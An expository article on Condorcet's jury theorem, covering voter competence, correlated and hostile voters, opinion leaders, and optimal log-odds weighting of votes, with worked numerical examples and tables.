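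So the argument works if uninformed voters guess at random, but it can fail if even slightly more than half of them act on a mistaken belief. Romaniega Sancho cites the economist Bryan Caplan's *The Myth of the Rational Voter* as a possible reason to expect voters to lean towards the wrong answer.

Ben-Yashar and Zahavi (2010), in *The Condorcet jury theorem and extension of the franchise*, defend a large electorate in a different way, with a result that also applies to small groups. They consider groups made up of coin-flippers and informed voters, where each informed voter has the same probability, above one half, of being right. If an odd-sized group already has at least one coin-flipper, adding one informed voter and one coin-flipper always makes its majority decisions more accurate.

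Their simpler proof adds the two people one at a time, first the informed voter and then the coin-flipper. The informed voter helps because the coin-flippers already in the group make decisions won by one vote less reliable than her own judgment. Adding the new coin-flipper then changes nothing, since her vote only replaces the coin toss that would have settled a tie. For example, a group with competences 0.7, 0.7 and 0.5 is right 70% of the time. Adding voters of 0.7 and 0.5 raises this to 72.1%.

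Ben-Yashar and Zahavi conclude that democracy is "not encumbered by rational ignorance" as long as there are as many informed voters as ignorant ones. Rationally ignorant voters have decided that learning about the issue is not worth the effort. Ben-Yashar and Zahavi leave open whether accuracy approaches 1 as more pairs of one informed and one ignorant voter join. It does, by the rule about averages, because average competence stays a fixed distance above one half when the two kinds are equal in number.

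This result, like the miracle of aggregation, depends on the uninformed voters being right at least as often as a coin flip. If the second newcomer in the example has a competence of 0.4 instead of 0.5, accuracy falls from 70% to 69%.

Voters who are neither ignorant nor hostile can still be less accurate than a coin flip on some questions. *Rational Incompetence of Voters* (Cato, 2025) describes voters who each receive signal A or signal B and reason perfectly about it. The options L and R are equally likely to be correct. If L is correct, 30% of voters receive A and 70% receive B. If R is correct, 10% receive A and 90% receive B. Because A is more common when L is correct and B is more common when R is correct, a rational voter votes for L after receiving A and for R after receiving B. Each voter is then right 90% of the time when R is correct, but only 30% of the time when L is.

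A large majority therefore chooses R every time and is right half the time. A single voter, who is right 60% of the time on average, does better. This case cannot arise in the model of majority voting, where a voter's competence is the same whichever option is correct.

Cato compares such signals to the symptoms of COVID-19. In his illustrative figures, 10% of infected people lose their sense of taste or smell, compared with 1% of people whose fever has another cause. The symptom is strong evidence of infection, but relying on it alone would miss 90% of cases. If voters' signals are this lopsided, adding more voters will not help a simple majority.

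A different voting rule would help. In the first example, L receives about 30% of the votes when it is correct and 10% when it is not, so a large group that chose L whenever it received more than 20% of the votes would almost always be right. But to set such a threshold, the group would have to know how lopsided the signals are.

### Groups with the same average

Two groups of the same size and average competence can differ in accuracy, because spreading competence unequally changes the amount of random variation. The variance of the number of correct votes is

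n × a × (1 − a) − [sum of all the (p_i − a)²]

where a is the average competence. Hoeffding (1956), in *On the Distribution of the Number of Successes in Independent Trials*, notes that the variance is highest when all the probabilities are equal. Spread makes the result more predictable while leaving the surplus unchanged. This helps a group whose surplus is positive and hurts one whose surplus is negative.

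The majority of a hundred voters, each with competence 0.55, is right about 84% of the time. If half the voters instead have competence 0.95 and half 0.15, the average is the same, but the majority is right more than 95% of the time. Uneven competence has the opposite effect when the average is 0.45. The majority is right about 16% of the time if all hundred voters have competence 0.45, but less than 5% of the time if fifty have 0.85 and fifty have 0.05.

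Hoeffding's theorem makes this exact for any odd number of voters n. Among groups with the same average voter accuracy, the one whose voters are all equally accurate makes the least accurate majority decisions if that average is at least ½ + 1/(2n), and the most accurate if it is at most ½ − 1/(2n). The first threshold is 0.667 for three voters, 0.545 for eleven and 0.505 for 101. Arrhenius and Markström's claim about unequal groups lacks this condition on the average.

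Gleser (1975), in a paper also called *On the Distribution of the Number of Successes in Independent Trials*, extended the comparison to pairs of unequal groups. Partly averaging a group's competences, for example by replacing voters at 0.9 and 0.5 with voters at 0.8 and 0.6, cannot make the group more accurate if the expected number of correct votes is at least one more than a bare majority.

When average competence lies between Hoeffding's two thresholds, differences in competence can raise or lower the majority's accuracy, whether the average is above or below one half. Owen and colleagues give the example of three voters with competences 0.72, 0.72 and 0. Their average is only 0.48, but the majority is right whenever both good voters are, with probability 0.72 × 0.72 = 0.518. Three voters at 0.48 each would be right with probability 0.47. Conversely, the earlier trio at 1, 0.28 and 0.28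 is wrong whenever both weak voters are, which also has probability 0.518.

They also work out which distribution gives the highest accuracy for a given average:

- If the competences add up to at least a bare majority of the votes, the best distribution makes a majority of the voters perfect. The group is then never wrong. A trio with an average of 0.7, for example, could have competences of 1, 1 and 0.1.
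- If the average is close to one half but too low for that, the best distribution gives a bare minority a competence of 0 and shares all the competence equally among the rest.
- If the average is lower still, the best distribution is an equal one.

In a narrow range of averages between the last two cases, the best distribution shares the competence among more than a bare majority of voters but not all of them. Exchanging right and wrong in these results gives the least accurate distributions. When the average is near one half, for example, the worst distribution has a bare minority of perfect voters, and the others share the remaining competence.

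These odd distributions do well because they waste few correct votes. The expected number of correct votes is fixed, and correct votes beyond a bare majority don't help the group. When three equally accurate voters are all right, one of their votes is unnecessary. The trio with accuracies of 0.72, 0.72 and 0 never has more correct votes than it needs, because it can be right only by two votes to one. A political party gains in the same way when it wins many districts narrowly and loses a few heavily.

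The effect is easiest to see when the average is exactly one half. A trio at 0.75, 0.75 and 0 has an accuracy of 0.5625, and the best group of five, with three voters at 5/6 and two at 0, reaches 0.579. For any odd n, the best distribution gives an accuracy of

(n / (n + 1))^((n + 1)/2)

which approaches 1/√e, or about 0.61, as n grows. The worst distribution approaches 0.39. Owen and colleagues remark that a group of people who are on average "half-wits", meaning that they are right half the time, can therefore be right anywhere from 39% to 61% of the time, however large it is.

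The normal approximation does not capture this because it gives 0.5 whenever the surplus is zero. The best group of 101 voters has 50 who are always wrong and 51 who are right 99% of the time. Their votes vary so little that the number of correct votes does not follow a bell curve. More ordinary mixtures do come close to 0.5 at the break-even share. With 100 voters who are right 60% of the time and 20 who are always wrong, the exact majority accuracy is 0.503.

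Such exceptions matter only when voters' average accuracy is very close to one half. According to formulas that Owen and colleagues derive, three voters deciding by majority are always more accurate than a coin flip if their average is above 0.529, and always less accurate if it is below 0.471. An average above 0.514 guarantees better-than-chance accuracy for eleven voters, and an average above 0.502 does so for 101.

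### When the average drifts towards one half

Electorates often grow by adding people who know less than the existing voters, so average competence may fall as the group grows. Strnad's "Flooding Danger" shows that the majority's accuracy may then fail to approach 1, even if average competence stays above one half at every size.

The accuracy of a large majority depends on how quickly average competence falls toward one half as voters are added. If the surplus, meaning the expected number of correct votes beyond half, stays at 10, as when only coin-flippers join 100 voters of competence 0.6, the average is 0.6 with 100 voters, 0.51 with 1,000 and 0.501 with 10,000, and accuracy falls from 0.98 to 0.74 to 0.58. If the surplus grows in proportion to √n, the average is 0.6 with 100 voters, 0.51 with 10,000 and 0.501 with a million, and accuracy stays at about 0.98. If the surplus grows faster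 than √n, accuracy approaches 1 even if the average approaches one half.

Berend and Paroush prove that this is the exact dividing line. For independent voters, majority accuracy approaches 1 if and only if at least one of two conditions holds:

- The surplus divided by the standard deviation of the number of correct votes grows without limit.
- From some group size onwards, voters who are always right make up more than half of the group.

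The second condition covers groups with hardly any randomness. Berend and Paroush describe a group that starts with one voter of arbitrary competence and three perfect voters, then alternately adds always-wrong and perfect voters. The group's average competence approaches one half and its surplus never grows large, but its majority is always right from the third voter onwards.

In realistic groups, some fixed share of the voters will be neither almost always right nor almost always wrong. The standard deviation of the number of correct votes is then roughly proportional to √n, so the majority's accuracy approaches 1 exactly when (average competence − ½) × √n grows without limit. Berend and Paroush give an example in which competence approaches ½, with the i-th voter having competence ½ + 1/i^h from some point on. The majority's accuracy still approaches 1 if h is below ½, but not if h is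 above ½, because the later voters are then too close to guessing at random.

### How often the condition holds

Romaniega Sancho asks how likely the condition is to hold when nobody knows the voters' competences. In his model, each voter's competence is a random number between 0 and 1, drawn independently. He argues that one should not favour either side before seeing any evidence, so the average of the distribution should be one half. He proves that, with probability one, accuracy then fails to approach 1. The result still holds if the voters' distributions differ slightly, as long as the differences add up to a finite total.

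The surplus in this model behaves like a random walk: each new voter moves it up or down by a random amount, with no tendency in either direction. After n voters its typical size is proportional to √n. The standard deviation grows at the same rate, so the ratio of the surplus to the standard deviation does not grow steadily. If every competence between 0 and 1 is equally likely, a calculation from Romaniega Sancho's proof shows that a very large group has only about a 3.5% chance of an accuracy above 0.9. It has the same chance of an accuracy below 0.1, and in about two cases out of three its accuracy lies between 0.25 and 0.75.

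Including informed voters does not change the result if the overall average is still one half. For example, if the distribution gives each person a 10% chance of always being right, a large group will almost certainly contain about that share of perfect voters. But the other 90% must then have an average accuracy of about 0.44, which cancels the informed voters' contribution.

The result depends heavily on the average being exactly one half. Romaniega Sancho also proves that accuracy almost surely approaches 1 if the average of the distribution is above one half, and that the majority almost surely ends up wrong if it is below. Assumed averages of 0.49 and 0.51 therefore give opposite predictions for a large enough electorate. Very little evidence about voters in general would move the prediction away from his starting case of exactly one half.

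The assumption that voters' competences are independent of one another is harder to defend. Someone who tested a thousand voters and found an average competence of 0.7 would expect the next voter to be better than a coin flip too. In Romaniega Sancho's model she could not conclude this, because she can't infer one voter's competence from another's. He notes that if all voters share a single unknown competence, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely, the probability that accuracy approaches 1 changes to one half.

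A more natural model lies between these two. Voters' competences vary around a common average that depends on the question, the schools and the news, and nobody knows that average exactly. The chance that a very large majority is reliable is then the chance that this average is above one half. Someone with no idea whether the average is above or below one half should put that chance at 50%, far more than zero but far less than people often take Condorcet's theorem to imply.

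## Voters who err together or vote wrongly on purpose

The formula for adding two voters to an odd-sized group multiplies their competences, which is correct only if they judge independently. Suppose instead that one newcomer always copies the other. They are then both right with probability q and both wrong with probability 1 − q, so

new accuracy = old accuracy + q × A − (1 − q) × B

where A is again the chance that the correct side of the old group trails by one vote, and B the chance that it leads by one.

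The quiz team of three, each with competence 0.7, is wrong by one vote with probability A = 0.189 and right by one vote with probability B = 0.441. If two friends of competence 0.6 join and one copies the other, they correct a wrong decision with probability 0.113 and overturn a right one with probability 0.176. The team's accuracy falls from 0.784 to 0.721, compared with 0.7815 if the friends judge independently. Two independent coin-flippers would lower the team's accuracy by exactly as much as the copying pair. The table compares the effect of different pairs on the team.

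| Competence of each newcomer | Independent | Always agree | Agree as rarely as possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.837 | 0.784 | 0.860 |
| 0.6 | 0.7815 | 0.721 | 0.822 |
| 0.5 | 0.721 | 0.658 | 0.784 |
| 0.3 | 0.585 | 0.532 | 0.608 |
| 0 | 0.343 | 0.343 | 0.343 |

Two voters who are each right 60% of the time must agree at least 20% of the time. If they agree only that often, they are right whenever they agree, and they make the team more accurate. Two voters who guess at random but always disagree cancel each other's votes and do no harm. Two voters who are always wrong already vote the same way, so it makes no difference if one copies the other.

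When one voter copies another, the pair amounts to one voter with two votes. Adding the pair to a group of equally competent voters improves the group's accuracy only if the pair is more accurate than each existing voter. If the existing voters have a competence of 0.7, the pair needs a competence above 0.7, while two independent newcomers each need only a competence above 0.604.

Partial copying does part of the damage of full copying. The *correlation* between two votes is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always match. Compared with an independent pair, a pair with correlation c lowers the team's accuracy by a further c × q × (1 − q) × (B − A). Correlation between newcomers therefore lowers accuracy whenever the old group is right more often than wrong in decisions decided by a margin of one vote.

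### The range that dependence allows

When all the voters may depend on one another, their competences are a poor guide to the majority's accuracy. In *Is Independence Good For Combining Classifiers?*, Kuncheva, Whitaker and colleagues list all 28 ways in which three classifiers (programs that sort items into categories) can each be right on 6 of 10 questions. The majority is right on anywhere from 4 to 9 of the questions, while the majority vote of three independent voters of competence 0.6 would have an accuracy of 0.648.

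The three voters cast 18 correct votes between them, and the two extremes differ only in how they spread these votes over the questions.

| Number of questions on which | Best case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| all three are right | 0 | 4 |
| exactly two are right | 9 | 0 |
| exactly one is right | 0 | 6 |
| none is right | 1 | 0 |
| **the majority is right** | **9** | **4** |

In the best case, each pair of voters is right on three questions that the third gets wrong. Every win is by two votes to one, so no correct vote is wasted. In the worst case, the voters win four questions unanimously, wasting one correct vote on each, and lose six by two votes to one, wasting the one correct vote on each. Kuncheva, Whitaker and Shipp (2003) call these the "pattern of success" and the "pattern of failure" in *Limits on the majority vote accuracy in classifier fusion*.

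The same counting gives limits for any odd group of n voters with competence p. A bare majority is m = (n + 1)/2 votes. Each right decision uses up at least m correct votes, and each wrong decision at least m wrong ones, so majority accuracy lies between

1 − n × (1 − p) / m and n × p / m

unless these values fall below 0 or rise above 1, which then become the limits. For a very large group of voters with competence 0.6, accuracy can be anywhere from 0.2 to 1.

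Of the 28 arrangements, 12 do better than independent voters would, 11 score exactly 6, and 5 score lower than that. Kuncheva and colleagues point out that these counts are not probabilities, because nobody knows which arrangements are common in practice.

Knowing the correlation between each pair of voters narrows the range of possible majority accuracy but doesn't determine it. In three of the 28 arrangements, every pair of voters is right together on exactly 4 questions, which gives every pair a correlation of 1/6. The majority is right on 4 questions when all three voters are right together on 4, on 6 when they are right together on 3, and on 8 when they are right together on 2.

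Kaniovski (2008), in *Aggregation of Correlated Votes and Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, assumes that the only dependence among voters is between pairs. Positive correlation then always lowers the accuracy of a group of equally competent, better-than-chance voters, and negative correlation raises it. For three voters of competence 0.6 with correlation c, his formula gives an accuracy of 0.648 − 0.144 × c, so the group is less accurate than a single member when c exceeds one third. Under a different assumption, he finds groups whose accuracy does not depend on the correlation.

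### Opinion leaders

Votes often become correlated because many people listen to the same person. Boland, Proschan and Tong modelled this in 1989 with an *opinion leader*, an outsider who forms a judgment but has no vote. Each voter adopts the leader's choice with probability π and otherwise judges independently.

In a large group of voters with competence p above one half, the majority is right whenever the leader is. If the leader is wrong, only the voters who ignore her can be right, and they make up a share (1 − π) × p of the group. That share is more than half if

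π < 1 − 1/(2p)

Below this limit, the majority in a large group is almost always right, even when the leader is wrong. Above it, the majority is exactly as accurate as the leader, however many people vote. The limit equals the break-even share of always-wrong voters because all of the leader's followers vote wrongly when she is wrong.

*When Diversity in Voting Trumps Ability* (Karge, 2025) gives a version of the limit for votes with several options, in which people may vote for more than one. This limit is d / (1 + d), where d is the amount by which an average voter's chance of choosing the correct option exceeds their chance of choosing any given wrong one. With two options and one vote each, d is 2p − 1 and the two limits are the same.

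*Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) translates the model into correlations. If the leader is exactly as competent as the voters, any two votes have correlation π², where π is the chance that a voter follows her. It is squared because both voters must follow her for their votes to be linked.

| Competence of voters | Highest safe chance of following the leader | Correlation between votes at that point |
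|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 2.0% | 0.0004 |
| 0.6 | 16.7% | 0.028 |
| 0.7 | 28.6% | 0.082 |
| 0.8 | 37.5% | 0.141 |
| 0.9 | 44.4% | 0.198 |

When voters have competence 0.6, a correlation of 0.03 between their votes would be hard to notice, yet it is enough to make a million voters no more accurate than one.

A good leader can still help a small group. If three voters of competence 0.6 each follow a leader of competence 0.9 with probability 0.3, the accuracy of their majority decision rises from 0.648 to 0.766. With 101 such voters, the same leader lowers it from 0.979 to about 0.905, because the group would be more accurate than she is if its members voted independently.

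### Shared evidence

Voters who never communicate can still depend on the same few sources. Pivato (2016), in *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters*, describes a result by Dietrich and List that a large group cannot be more reliable than the sources all its members rely on. If every juror judges only by the testimony of three independent witnesses, each right 70% of the time, the jury's accuracy cannot exceed 0.784, however large the jury is. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* covers the extreme case in which voters merely reproduce a single source.

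Questions that vary in difficulty have a similar effect. *A Law of Large Numbers for Weighted Majority* (Häggström, Kalai and Mossel, 2004) describes an election in which chance first sets a number t, and then every voter independently chooses the better candidate with probability t. Suppose t is uniformly distributed between 0.2 and 1, so that each voter is right 60% of the time on average. With very many voters, the majority is almost always right when t is above one half and almost always wrong when t is below it, so its accuracy is close to 0.5 / 0.8, or 0.625. Three voters already reach 0.616, so adding more voters improves accuracy by less than one percentage point.

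### How much correlation a large majority can bear

Kaniovski reports that Krishna Ladha proved in 1992 that Condorcet's conclusions survive if the average correlation between voters stays below a certain limit. The reason lies in the variance of the share of correct votes. For n equally competent voters with average correlation c, it is

p × (1 − p) × [c + (1 − c) / n]

When voters are independent, c is zero and the variance of the share of correct votes shrinks towards zero as the group grows. A fixed positive correlation keeps the variance from falling below c × p × (1 − p), so even in a very large group that share may have a real chance of dropping below one half.

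A one-sided version of Chebyshev's inequality limits that chance. In a very large group, the majority is wrong with a probability of at most

c × p × (1 − p) / [c × p × (1 − p) + (p − ½)²]

This is less than 1 − p, the error rate of a single voter, if c is below ((p − ½) / p)². The majority of a large group is then certain to be more accurate than one of its members. This limit on c equals the correlation in the table for opinion leaders. It cannot be higher in general, because an opinion leader with slightly more influence makes the majority only as accurate as one voter.

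Many groups with higher correlations are still more accurate than their members. In the example with varying difficulty, the correlation between votes is 0.22, eight times the limit for voters of competence 0.6, yet the majority is slightly more accurate than a single voter. Accuracy can even reach 1. In *Condorcet Jury Theorem*, Peleg and Zamir combine voters who are always right with others whose votes may depend on one another in any way. As long as the perfect voters are in the majority, the group is never wrong, even if all the others copy the same person.

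Accuracy approaches 1 if the average correlation between votes falls towards zero as the group grows, while average competence stays clearly above one half. Pivato shows that the correlation falls in this way in a social network where neighbours influence one another, provided the network does not have too many connections. Pivato also shows that if voters discuss the question before voting, votes that were only weakly correlated stay that way as long as nobody has too much influence on the discussion.

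### Hostile voters

When all votes count equally, a hostile voter does the most harm by always voting for the wrong option, since a vote for the correct option can never make it less likely to win. This assumes that the other voters do not see the hostile voter's choice before casting their own votes.

To follow this policy, he has to know the right answer. Without any knowledge, he is in effect a random voter.

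Hostile voters who know nothing can do somewhat more harm by voting as a *bloc*, a set of voters who always vote the same way as each other. Two such voters added to the three-member quiz team lower its accuracy to 0.658 if they share one coin toss, compared with 0.721 if each tosses a separate coin. Even a bloc large enough to dictate every result cannot push the group's accuracy below one half, because it picks the right option by chance half the time.

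Hostile voters who know a little can do much more harm by sharing their knowledge. Suppose that 10,000 honest voters and 2,500 hostile ones each judge correctly with probability 0.6, independently of one another. If each hostile voter votes against his own judgment, the correct option gets about 6,000 honest and 1,000 hostile votes and wins with 7,000 out of 12,500. If the hostile voters first take a secret vote among themselves, their majority is almost certainly right, by Condorcet's theorem. All 2,500 then vote for the other option, which wins by about 6,500 to 6,000.

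### How large a hostile bloc has to be

A bloc of b hostile voters who know the correct answer and vote against it wins if the correct option leads by less than b votes among the honest voters. If the lead is exactly b, a coin toss decides the tie. With n independent honest voters of competence p, the lead averages n × (2p − 1) and has a standard deviation of 2 × √(n × p × (1 − p)), which is close to √n when p is near one half.

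If each of n honest voters votes by coin flip, the average lead is zero, but chance typically produces a lead of about √n for one option or the other. The correct option leads by more than √n only about 16% of the time. A bloc of √n hostile voters who all choose the wrong option therefore makes the group wrong about 84% of the time, and a bloc twice that size does so about 98% of the time. To reach 84%, the bloc needs only 100 voters against 10,000 coin-flippers, or 1,000 against a million.

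Voters who are clearly competent produce a lead that grows in proportion to n, so the bloc must grow at the same rate to overcome it. The table gives the approximate size of a bloc that makes the group wrong 84% of the time.

| Honest voters | Competence 0.5 | Competence 0.51 | Competence 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 12 | 30 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 300 | 2,100 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 21,000 | 201,000 |

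With a million honest voters, the bloc makes up 0.1% of all voters if the honest ones have competence 0.5, 2.1% if they have competence 0.51 and 16.7% if they have competence 0.6. The last two figures are almost exactly the break-even shares. A bloc of a few times √n voters is enough only if the honest voters' competence exceeds 0.5 by no more than about 1/√n, which is 0.01 for 10,000 voters and 0.001 for a million.

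These small blocs are powerful only because independent errors nearly cancel out, which leaves the honest vote very close. Real electorates seldom split so evenly, since shared news and loyalties push many people the same way. If any two of the million coin-flippers' votes have a correlation of 0.01, and the lead still follows a bell curve, its standard deviation is about 100,000 votes instead of 1,000. A hostile bloc of 1,000 then changes the result about 0.4% of the time, compared with 34% when the honest voters are independent. Correlation therefore makes a small bloc less likely to decide the result, although it also makes the electorate less accurate.

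### When a unanimous vote must be wrong

Shapley and Grofman (1984) describe a group of three in which one member is certain to vote wrongly, perhaps because he was bribed. Nobody knows which member it is, and each is equally likely. The other two each vote correctly with probability r, independently of each other.

Suppose two honest members each vote correctly with probability r = 0.9 and a corrupt third member always votes wrongly. A member picked at random then has a competence of 0.6. The majority is right only when both honest members are, which has probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Three independent voters of competence 0.6 would have a majority accuracy of 0.648. The trio does better because its errors are negatively correlated. If one member votes wrongly, he is probably the corrupt one, so the others are probably right.

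The three can agree only if both honest members make a mistake, so a unanimous vote must be wrong. The group can therefore improve its accuracy by following two-to-one votes and reversing unanimous ones. It is then right with probability r² + (1 − r)², or 0.82. No weighted majority with positive weights can match this, because it always chooses an option that gets every vote.

Shapley and Grofman prove that no rule, however strange, is more accurate than majority voting when the voters are interchangeable, as they are here, and the larger side is more likely to be right than wrong for every possible split of the votes. The second condition holds for independent voters who are equally competent and better than chance. It fails in the trio because a three-to-nothing vote is never right.

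Reversing unanimous votes is also dangerous if the corrupt member finds out, because he can then vote for the correct option every time. If both honest members are right, the vote is unanimous and the group reverses it. If both are wrong, they outvote him. The group is right only when the honest members disagree, so its accuracy falls from 0.82 to 0.18. Always voting for the wrong option does the most harm only under rules where an extra vote never hurts the option that receives it.

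Grouping the voters gives a safer improvement. Shapley and Grofman imagine nine voters in three districts, each with one corrupt member and two honest ones who are each right with probability r = 0.9. A simple majority of all nine is right with probability 0.886. If each district decides by majority and the group follows two districts out of three, accuracy rises to 0.905. The gain comes from cases where the correct option wins two districts by two to one and gets no votes in the third, so it wins with only four of the nine votes. This works only if the group knows which voters belong together, and the result would be different if all the corrupt members were in one district.

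### Agreement is a different task

In computer science, Byzantine agreement is the problem of getting several computers to settle on a common value by exchanging messages when some of them may lie. If the messages are unsigned, the honest computers can be guaranteed to agree only if fewer than one third of all the computers are dishonest.

For example, suppose that one of three computers, A, B and C, sends false messages. A sends a value to B and C, which then compare what they received. B received "yes", but C reports receiving "no". Either A sent them different values or C misreported what it received, and B cannot tell which.

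Computers in a consensus protocol succeed if they agree on a value, whether or not it is true. In *Consensus learning*, Magureanu and Usher (2024) list the usual requirements for consensus. Every honest participant eventually decides, none decides twice, no two decide differently, and if all participants propose the same value, they adopt it. The last requirement applies even if the value is false. Magureanu and Usher count a participant as honest if it follows the procedure truthfully, so even a very inaccurate one can be honest.

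In a majority vote with a single public count, a hostile voter cannot tell different people different things, so the argument for the one-third limit does not apply. The limit is instead the break-even share of hostile voters. If hostile voters are always wrong and honest voters are right 75% of the time, that share also happens to be one third.

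## The most accurate weights when competence is known

The US Electoral College weights votes mostly by population, and the International Monetary Fund weights them mostly by money. A group that only wants the right answer should base its weights on competence instead. If the group knows each member's probability p of being right, and the members judge independently, the most accurate rule gives each member a weight equal to her log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)).

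### Deriving the weights

The result follows from Bayes' rule, the formula for updating probabilities from evidence. The new odds between two possibilities equal the old odds multiplied by the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of the evidence under the first possibility divided by its probability under the second. Here the votes are the evidence, and the two possibilities are that option X is correct and that option Y is correct.

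1. Before the vote, X and Y are equally likely to be correct, so the odds on X are 1.
2. A voter with competence p votes for X with probability p if X is correct, and with probability 1 − p if Y is correct. Her vote for X therefore multiplies the odds on X by p / (1 − p), and her vote for Y divides them by the same number.
3. Because the votes are independent, the group can multiply their effects. After the vote, the odds on X are the product of p_i / (1 − p_i) over everyone who voted for X, divided by the same product over everyone who voted for Y.
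4. X is the likelier option if these odds exceed 1. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums, so the group should choose X if the log-odds of its supporters add up to more than those of Y's supporters.

No rule based on the votes can be more accurate than the log-odds rule. Any rule, however complicated, chooses an option for each possible set of votes, and the log-odds rule chooses the more likely option for every set. If the two sums are equal, both options are equally likely, so a coin toss is as accurate as any other way of choosing.

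Suppose a doctor with competence 0.9 recommends an operation and two doctors with competence 0.6 advise against it. Her vote multiplies the odds that the operation is right by 9, and each of theirs divides them by 1.5, so the odds are 4 to 1. The operation is the right choice with probability 0.8, although most of the doctors oppose it. If six doctors with competence 0.6 opposed her, the odds would fall to about 0.8 to 1, and the group should side with the six.

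| Competence | Factor by which a vote multiplies the odds | Log-odds | Equivalent number of votes at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.51 | 1.04 | 0.040 | 0.1 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.405 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 2.33 | 0.847 | 2.1 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 1.386 | 3.4 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 2.197 | 5.4 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 4.595 | 11.3 |

A coin-flipper gets no weight, because her vote is equally likely whichever option is correct. A voter who is always right has infinite log-odds, so the group should follow her vote. A voter who is right less than half the time gets a negative weight, so her vote counts for the option she rejects.

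Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush published the result in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982). One of their examples is a firm whose production, marketing and personnel managers share a goal but differ in how well they can judge the way to reach it. Shapley and Grofman arrived at the same result independently, then learned that engineers and computer scientists already knew its mathematics, which appears in a 1961 Stanford thesis on building reliable digital systems and a 1973 textbook on pattern recognition. Berend and Kontorovich (2015), in *A Finite Sample Analysis of the Naive Bayes Classifier*, trace it to work on hypothesis testing by the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson in 1933. In machine learning the rule is called "naive Bayes", where "naive" refers to the assumption of independence.

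### A group of five

Shapley and Grofman consider a group of two voters with competence 0.9 and three with competence 0.6. A simple majority is right with probability 0.877, which is lower than the 0.900 of either strong voter alone. Log-odds weights raise the group's accuracy to 0.927.

Each strong voter has a weight of 2.197 and each weak voter 0.405. The three weak voters have a total weight of 1.216, less than one strong voter has. If the two strong voters agree, they therefore decide the result. If they disagree, their votes cancel, and the majority of the weak voters decides.

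Both strong voters are right with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and they disagree with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. The majority of the three weak voters is right with probability 0.648. The group's accuracy is therefore 0.81 + 0.18 × 0.648 = 0.927.

A simple majority reaches a different decision from the weighted vote only when all three weak voters oppose both strong ones, which happens in 5.4% of votes. It then adopts the weak voters' choice, although the strong voters are right in 24 of 25 such cases.

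Shapley and Grofman say they use natural logarithms, but the weights printed in their paper are base-10 logarithms, such as 0.9542 for a competence of 0.9 instead of 2.197. This does not affect their conclusions, because a natural logarithm is always about 2.303 times the base-10 one, and multiplying every weight by the same positive number changes no decision. But a group that mixed the two kinds would give some members too much weight relative to others, which could lead to mistakes.

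### Weight and influence

A voter's best weight depends only on her own competence, not on who else is in the group or how large it is. Shapley and Grofman call this "quite counterintuitive". Grofman and colleagues compare it to Bayes' rule, where the order in which evidence arrives does not affect the resulting probability.

A voter's influence on the result, unlike her weight, depends on the other voters' competences. In the trio with competences 0.55, 0.60 and 0.70, the best member outweighs the other two together, so they have no influence. If the weakest member improves to 0.65, any two members outweigh the third. The 0.60 member then has as much influence as anyone else, although her weight is still 0.405.

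Many sets of weights lead to the same decisions, because decisions depend only on which combinations of voters can win. In the group of five, the two strong voters could have 0.47 each and the weak ones 0.02, or the strong voters 0.26 and the weak ones 0.16. The weights can even differ among equally competent voters, with 0.32 and 0.20 for the strong voters and 0.18, 0.16 and 0.15 for the weak ones. But each of these sets suits only some groups. Shapley and Grofman note that log-odds, or fixed multiples of them, are the only weights that always stay correct when a person moves from group to group.

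With the right weights, a group is never less accurate than its best member or a simple majority, because the proof compares rules that include following either one. Admitting another voter also never lowers accuracy, because the group could always give her no weight. The two friends of competence 0.6 lower the accuracy of the quiz team's simple majority, but under log-odds weights accuracy stays at 0.784. Their combined weight of 0.811 cannot overturn even a two-to-one decision among the three members of competence 0.7, where the majority leads by 0.847. If a third such friend joins, the three friends can overturn a two-to-one decision when they all agree, and accuracy rises to 0.797. A simple majority of the six would reach only 0.766.

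| Competences | What log-odds weights amount to | Best member | Simple majority | Weighted majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70, 0.60, 0.55 | The best member decides | 0.700 | 0.673 | 0.700 |
| 0.70, 0.65, 0.60 | Simple majority | 0.700 | 0.719 | 0.719 |
| 0.8, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | The best member decides unless all the others disagree | 0.800 | 0.752 | 0.805 |
| 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.6, 0.6 | The three best decide by simple majority | 0.800 | 0.869 | 0.896 |
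| 0.9, 0.9, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | The weak voters break ties | 0.900 | 0.877 | 0.927 |

*A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of Correct Decision* (Nitzan and Paroush, 1984) states when each of the simpler rules is best. The best member should decide alone if her log-odds exceed the sum of everybody else's. A voter of competence 0.9 should therefore overrule five voters of competence 0.6, but not six. The group can ignore its weakest members if their combined weight is smaller than the narrowest possible lead among the rest. In the fourth row of the table, that lead is one voter of competence 0.8, with a weight of 1.386, while the two weak voters have a combined weight of 0.811.

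These weights are chosen only for accuracy. Dietrich acknowledges in *General representation of epistemically optimal procedures* that the approach neglects procedural fairness, such as the idea that everyone should have an equal say.

### When a simple majority is already best

If all voters are equally competent and better than chance, they all have the same weight, and a simple majority is the most accurate rule. It can also be the most accurate rule when voters differ in competence, as the second row of the table shows. *Conditions for the optimality of simple majority decisions in pairwise choice situations* (1986) gives the exact condition as inequalities between the voters' weights.

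For an odd number of voters, a simple majority is the most accurate rule if every bare majority has at least as much total log-odds as the voters who oppose it. The hardest case is a bare majority of the weakest voters against the strongest. In a group of five, the three lowest log-odds must therefore add up to at least as much as the two highest. A group with competences 0.8, 0.75, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.7 just meets this condition, with 2.54 against 2.48.

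The condition for a simple majority to be optimal becomes stricter as the group grows. If 50 of 101 voters are stronger than the other 51, a simple majority is optimal only if the strong voters' log-odds of being correct are at most 2% higher than the others'. A simple majority is therefore almost never exactly the best rule in a large group.

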